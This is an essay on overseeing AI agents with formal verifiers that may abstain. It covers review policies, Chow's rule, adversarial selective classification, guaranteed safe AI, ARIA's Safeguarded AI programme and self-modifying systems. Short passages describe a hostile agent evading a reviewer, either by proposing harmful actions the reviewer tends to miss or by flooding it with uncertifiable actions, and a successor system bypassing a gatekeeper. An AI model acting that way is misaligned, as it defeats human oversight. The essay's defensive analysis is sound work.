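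According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to scaling these proofs to larger models is that people have written them by hand. The paper explores building them from crosscoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. AI systems could probably take over much of the proof writing, as they have for ordinary software, but they would still need explanations that cover more of the network, so that the proofs rely less on worst-case assumptions.

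## Using a verifier that may decline to oversee AI systems

Even the best neural-network verifiers leave some problems unsettled, and none of them can handle a large language model. An overseer who relies on such tools needs a policy for cases where the verifier returns "don't know". The overseer can refuse the case, pass it to a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes, or ask for more evidence.

### What happens to the uncertified cases

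Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a sound verifier certifies 700. A sound verifier never certifies a harmful action, so all 10 are among the other 300. A reviewer who misses one in ten harmful actions would let one through when examining those 300. Without the verifier, the reviewer would still let one through but would have to examine all 1,000.

The table compares the options, assuming that the reviewer never blocks a harmless action and that the agent can, when asked, prove that 200 of the 290 uncertified harmless actions are safe.

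| Policy | Harmful actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked | Actions to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, review everything | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review the 300 | 1 | 0 | 300 |
| Refuse the 300 | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| Ask for proofs, review the rest | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Ask for proofs, refuse the rest | 0 | 90 | 0 |

So combining a verifier with a reviewer saves work but doesn't by itself prevent more harm. The reviewer could use the saved time to check each of the 300 actions three times, which is still less work than checking 1,000 once. If the three checks come from people or tools with different weaknesses, so that their errors are independent, all three will miss a given harmful action only one time in 1,000.

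A hostile agent can make the reviewer's job much harder. If it knows which kinds of harmful action the reviewer tends to overlook, it can propose ten of them, and all ten may go ahead. It can also overwhelm the reviewer with harmless actions that the verifier can't certify.

Leaving aside the reviewer's time, refusing the 300 uncertified actions is better than reviewing them if one harmful action does more damage than losing 290 harmless ones. An overseer might therefore refuse uncertified orders for synthetic DNA but only review uncertified changes to a calendar.

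Refusing isn't always safe, since a program that steers an aircraft can't stop mid-flight. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. When the monitor can't confirm that the main controller's next command is safe, the backup takes over. The proof then has to cover the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, but not the main controller, which can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

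### The price of a wrong answer

The statistical theory of this trade-off goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a smaller penalty, α. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, its average penalty is p. Chow's rule is therefore to answer if p is less than α, and otherwise to abstain. If approving a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a verdict, α is 0.001, and the overseer should approve only actions whose chance of being harmful is below one in 1,000. The SV-COMP scoring system, which makes a verdict worthwhile only above 94% confidence, works on the same principle.

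A program that follows such a rule is a selective classifier, which combines an ordinary classifier with a set of inputs on which it answers. It abstains on all other inputs. Unlike a sound verifier, it may be wrong on some of the inputs it answers. In 1990 Jyrki Kivinen showed that a program that must never err and may only rarely abstain needs exponentially many examples to learn even a class as simple as rectangles.

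*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that much of this research assumes a small, fixed penalty for abstaining. Chow's rule also requires a good estimate of p. Past cases can provide that estimate as long as new cases resemble them, but someone trying to get a harmful action approved will look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

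Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues study this harder situation in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). A learner trains a classifier on labelled examples. An adversary who knows the examples, the classifier and the learning method then chooses a batch of new inputs. The learner sees the whole batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to reject.

Seeing the whole batch is essential because almost every classifier makes some mistake, and an adversary who finds an input it gets wrong can send that input repeatedly. A program that considers each input separately will get it wrong every time, but in a batch the repeated inputs form a suspicious cluster.

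Suppose an action is harmful when some measurement of it lies in an unknown interval. In the training examples, every action measuring between 2 and 5 was harmful and every action measuring below 1 or above 7 was harmless, so the interval could end anywhere between 5 and 7. If 40 actions in a batch of 1,000 measure 6, some intervals that fit the examples include them and others don't. The algorithm Rejectron looks for a rule that agrees with its classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many actions in the batch, and it rejects the actions on which the two disagree. If only one action measured 6, Rejectron could accept the classifier's output, since that would cause at most one error.

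In the simplest version of the guarantee, normal inputs come from a distribution P and the new ones from any other distribution Q. With high probability,

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\text{ is rejected}]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\text{ gets a wrong answer}]\le\varepsilon.$$

There is no such limit on how many inputs from Q the learner rejects, because it may have to reject them all if they are unlike anything in the training data. The share of inputs from Q that it rejects is at most the share of normal inputs it rejects plus the statistical distance between P and Q.

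The training set must be larger when new inputs may not resemble the old ones. For n examples and a class of rules with d degrees of freedom (its VC dimension, which is 2 for intervals), ε is about √(d/n) instead of d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing ε to 1% for intervals takes 20,000 examples instead of 200. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

They also tested the approach by training a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, then giving it batches that contained capitals or many copies of letters it had misread. A version of the algorithm that needs no labels kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly the capitals and the repeated letters.

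An overseer who reviews an agent's actions once a day could use this method to catch a trick that the agent repeats. It offers less protection against a single disaster, because one wrong answer in 1,000 is well within a 1% limit. It also assumes that what counts as harmful stays the same, and that some rule in the class gets every case, or nearly every case, right. Goldwasser and colleagues add that rejections can fall unfairly on some people. Programs that had probably learned mostly from light-skinned faces made many more errors on dark-skinned ones, and a program that rejected those faces instead would still serve people with dark skin badly.

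### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for overseeing AI with verifiers is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to show that their systems are safe, using three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
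- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only what a system outputs. It can prove that a robot arm never receives a command above a certain speed, but not that the arm never hits anyone, which also depends on where people stand.

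The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. It can concern the whole system or a single output, so the AI may remain a black box. If the verifier can't supply the evidence, the system doesn't get its guarantee, so the framework can accommodate a verifier that abstains.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will contain errors. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

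$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million.

People are especially hard to model. A model can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then prove that a car is safe in every case. This makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the list includes jumping in front of the car at the last moment, the verifier can only certify a car that stays parked.

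### Can anyone specify and model harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

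An overseer who may decline to certify an action can handle borderline cases by counting every disputed outcome as harmful. A certificate then means the same thing to everyone, but fewer actions receive one. This rule doesn't help with outcomes that nobody thought of.

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such proposals promise far too much. Proofs are about symbols, and the sciences don't have complete rules for turning the physical world into symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain software faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

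Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating years of activity in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about it to start from, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

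A commenter on the essay calls this a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a machine that can't make certain known pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating anyone's body, but it doesn't stop a new pathogen. An overseer could instead let the machine make only sequences that experts have already judged harmless. That would stop new pathogens too, provided the experts are right, but it would also block a lot of legitimate research.

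In another comment on Dickson's essay, a co-author of an earlier proposal for provably safe systems replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. This is a good answer for a lock or a synthesis machine, which engineers can redesign, but a weaker one when the harm depends on people or viruses.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so such models must be possible. But a model good enough to make one dangerous plan work may be far too crude for a safety proof, which has to cover everything that could go wrong. They also point out, correctly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least states them openly, but stating the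 assumptions doesn't make them more accurate.

Researchers disagree about how well a learned world model could support verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the original. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use. An error anywhere between the sensors and the final action can lead to an unsafe decision. The average error can also be misleading, because an agent that searches for the best plan according to its model may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

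Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet. Ammann lists this as an open problem too. Cryptographic evidence of which program is running may be part of the solution, but finding hardware defects would still require physical inspection.

AI systems now write longer proofs than most people expected when Dickson wrote the essay. It predicted that AI would help with proofs but not soon with models and specifications, and the great successes so far have indeed concerned software.

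### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, *Safeguarded AI*, has moved in the same direction. It is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, a co-first author of the 2024 proposal, started it. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as electricity grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that checks such guarantees.

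In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million project to develop AI for this purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but by then they had.

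Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims mainly to make society more resilient. In an earlier American project, verified software withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. Ammann expects AI to make such software much cheaper.

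One of the new projects, Keystone, concerns AI systems more directly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says it aims to prove the correctness of the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Such a proof could show that one customer's queries never leak to another who shares the same processor, but it couldn't show that the model's answers are harmless. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks verifying security properties ninth in importance and notes that verification can't remove every risk.

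Ammann also wants better ways for people to write and examine specifications and assumptions, such as tools that show them edge cases they may have overlooked.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate covers the system the verifier examined. If the system then rewrites its own code, the overseer needs to know whether the new version is also safe.

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns the text of each version into the text of the next, and proves that, for many such rules, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next version is safe exactly if this one is". This property is semantic as long as what the next version does depends only on what the current version does, and it is non-trivial if the rule changes the status of some programs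 but not of others.

The paper also assumes that a program that never returns anything is unsafe. This excludes properties of the form "the program never does X", because such a program satisfies them. But the assumption is unnecessary, because Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change makes it stop answering every input except 0. The version after a safe one is therefore always unsafe, and an overseer who knows that the current version is safe can predict this without examining the program.

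The conclusion is right, though, for a more realistic kind of change. Suppose a harmless program only prints the text of another program, which then becomes the next version. That program could be T, which opens the safe if and only if P halts on x. So when an AI system writes its own successor, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the successor will be safe.

An overseer who may decline doesn't need such an algorithm. A gatekeeper can refuse to run any successor that doesn't come with a proof of its safety, and leave the current version running. If the first version is safe and the proof checker is sound, every version that ever runs is safe, by the same induction as for the licence program. Each successor's proof must include that it can't bypass or alter the gatekeeper.

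The paper calls this arrangement proof-carrying code and accepts that checking can be fast. It objects that the repeated checks have no general guarantee of correctness, and that certifying each version separately never certifies that safety will last. But if the checker is sound, every approval is correct, and the induction does combine the certificates into a guarantee of lasting safety. There is no guarantee that a safe successor will have a proof, so the system may get stuck at its current version.

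Lasting safety can be certified for some systems whose behaviour never stops changing. Suppose that version n of a program returns the number n, hands over to version n + 1, and does nothing else. Every version behaves differently, yet one short proof shows that none of them ever opens the safe. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita, who also claims that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

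The gatekeeper has considerable drawbacks. It rejects safe improvements that come without a proof, and the system has to wait for each verdict. As the paper points out, if the system runs the new version during the check, an uncertified system is acting until the verdict arrives. The gatekeeper would block nearly all improvements to large language models, since it would reject every retrained version.

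The paper acknowledges that its theorem may not apply if the overseer permits only a small, fixed set of changes. For instance, an agent could be allowed to edit its notes and settings but not its weights or permissions. A single proof that each permitted change preserves the property would then cover any number of changes, but the restriction would prevent some self-improvement.

### Supervisors of supervisors

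Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI system supervise another does not solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches can examine only part of that system's behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere. An equally capable supervisor is itself a general AI that modifies itself, so it needs a supervisor too. However many supervisors we add, the one at the top remains unverified. The paper applies this argument to debate and related methods in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems.

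The dilemma doesn't account for weak supervisors that check proofs. Necula and Lee's checker had no knowledge of network traffic, but it would reject every unsafe packet filter if the checker and its policy were correct. A proof checker doesn't need to modify itself, so the theorem about self-modification doesn't apply to it, and people can prove the checker correct, as Cai and colleagues did for Keel.

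The chain of supervisors then ends at a trusted base, which people have to accept on other grounds. If an AI system asks to replace the checker with one that accepts more axioms, the old checker generally can't confirm that the new one is sound, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People therefore have to decide whether to allow the replacement.

The regress is more troubling for the cases the verifier can't certify. If an AI system reviews the 300 uncertified actions, its miss rate of one in ten comes from tests, and the overseer has to measure that rate again whenever the reviewer or the agent changes.
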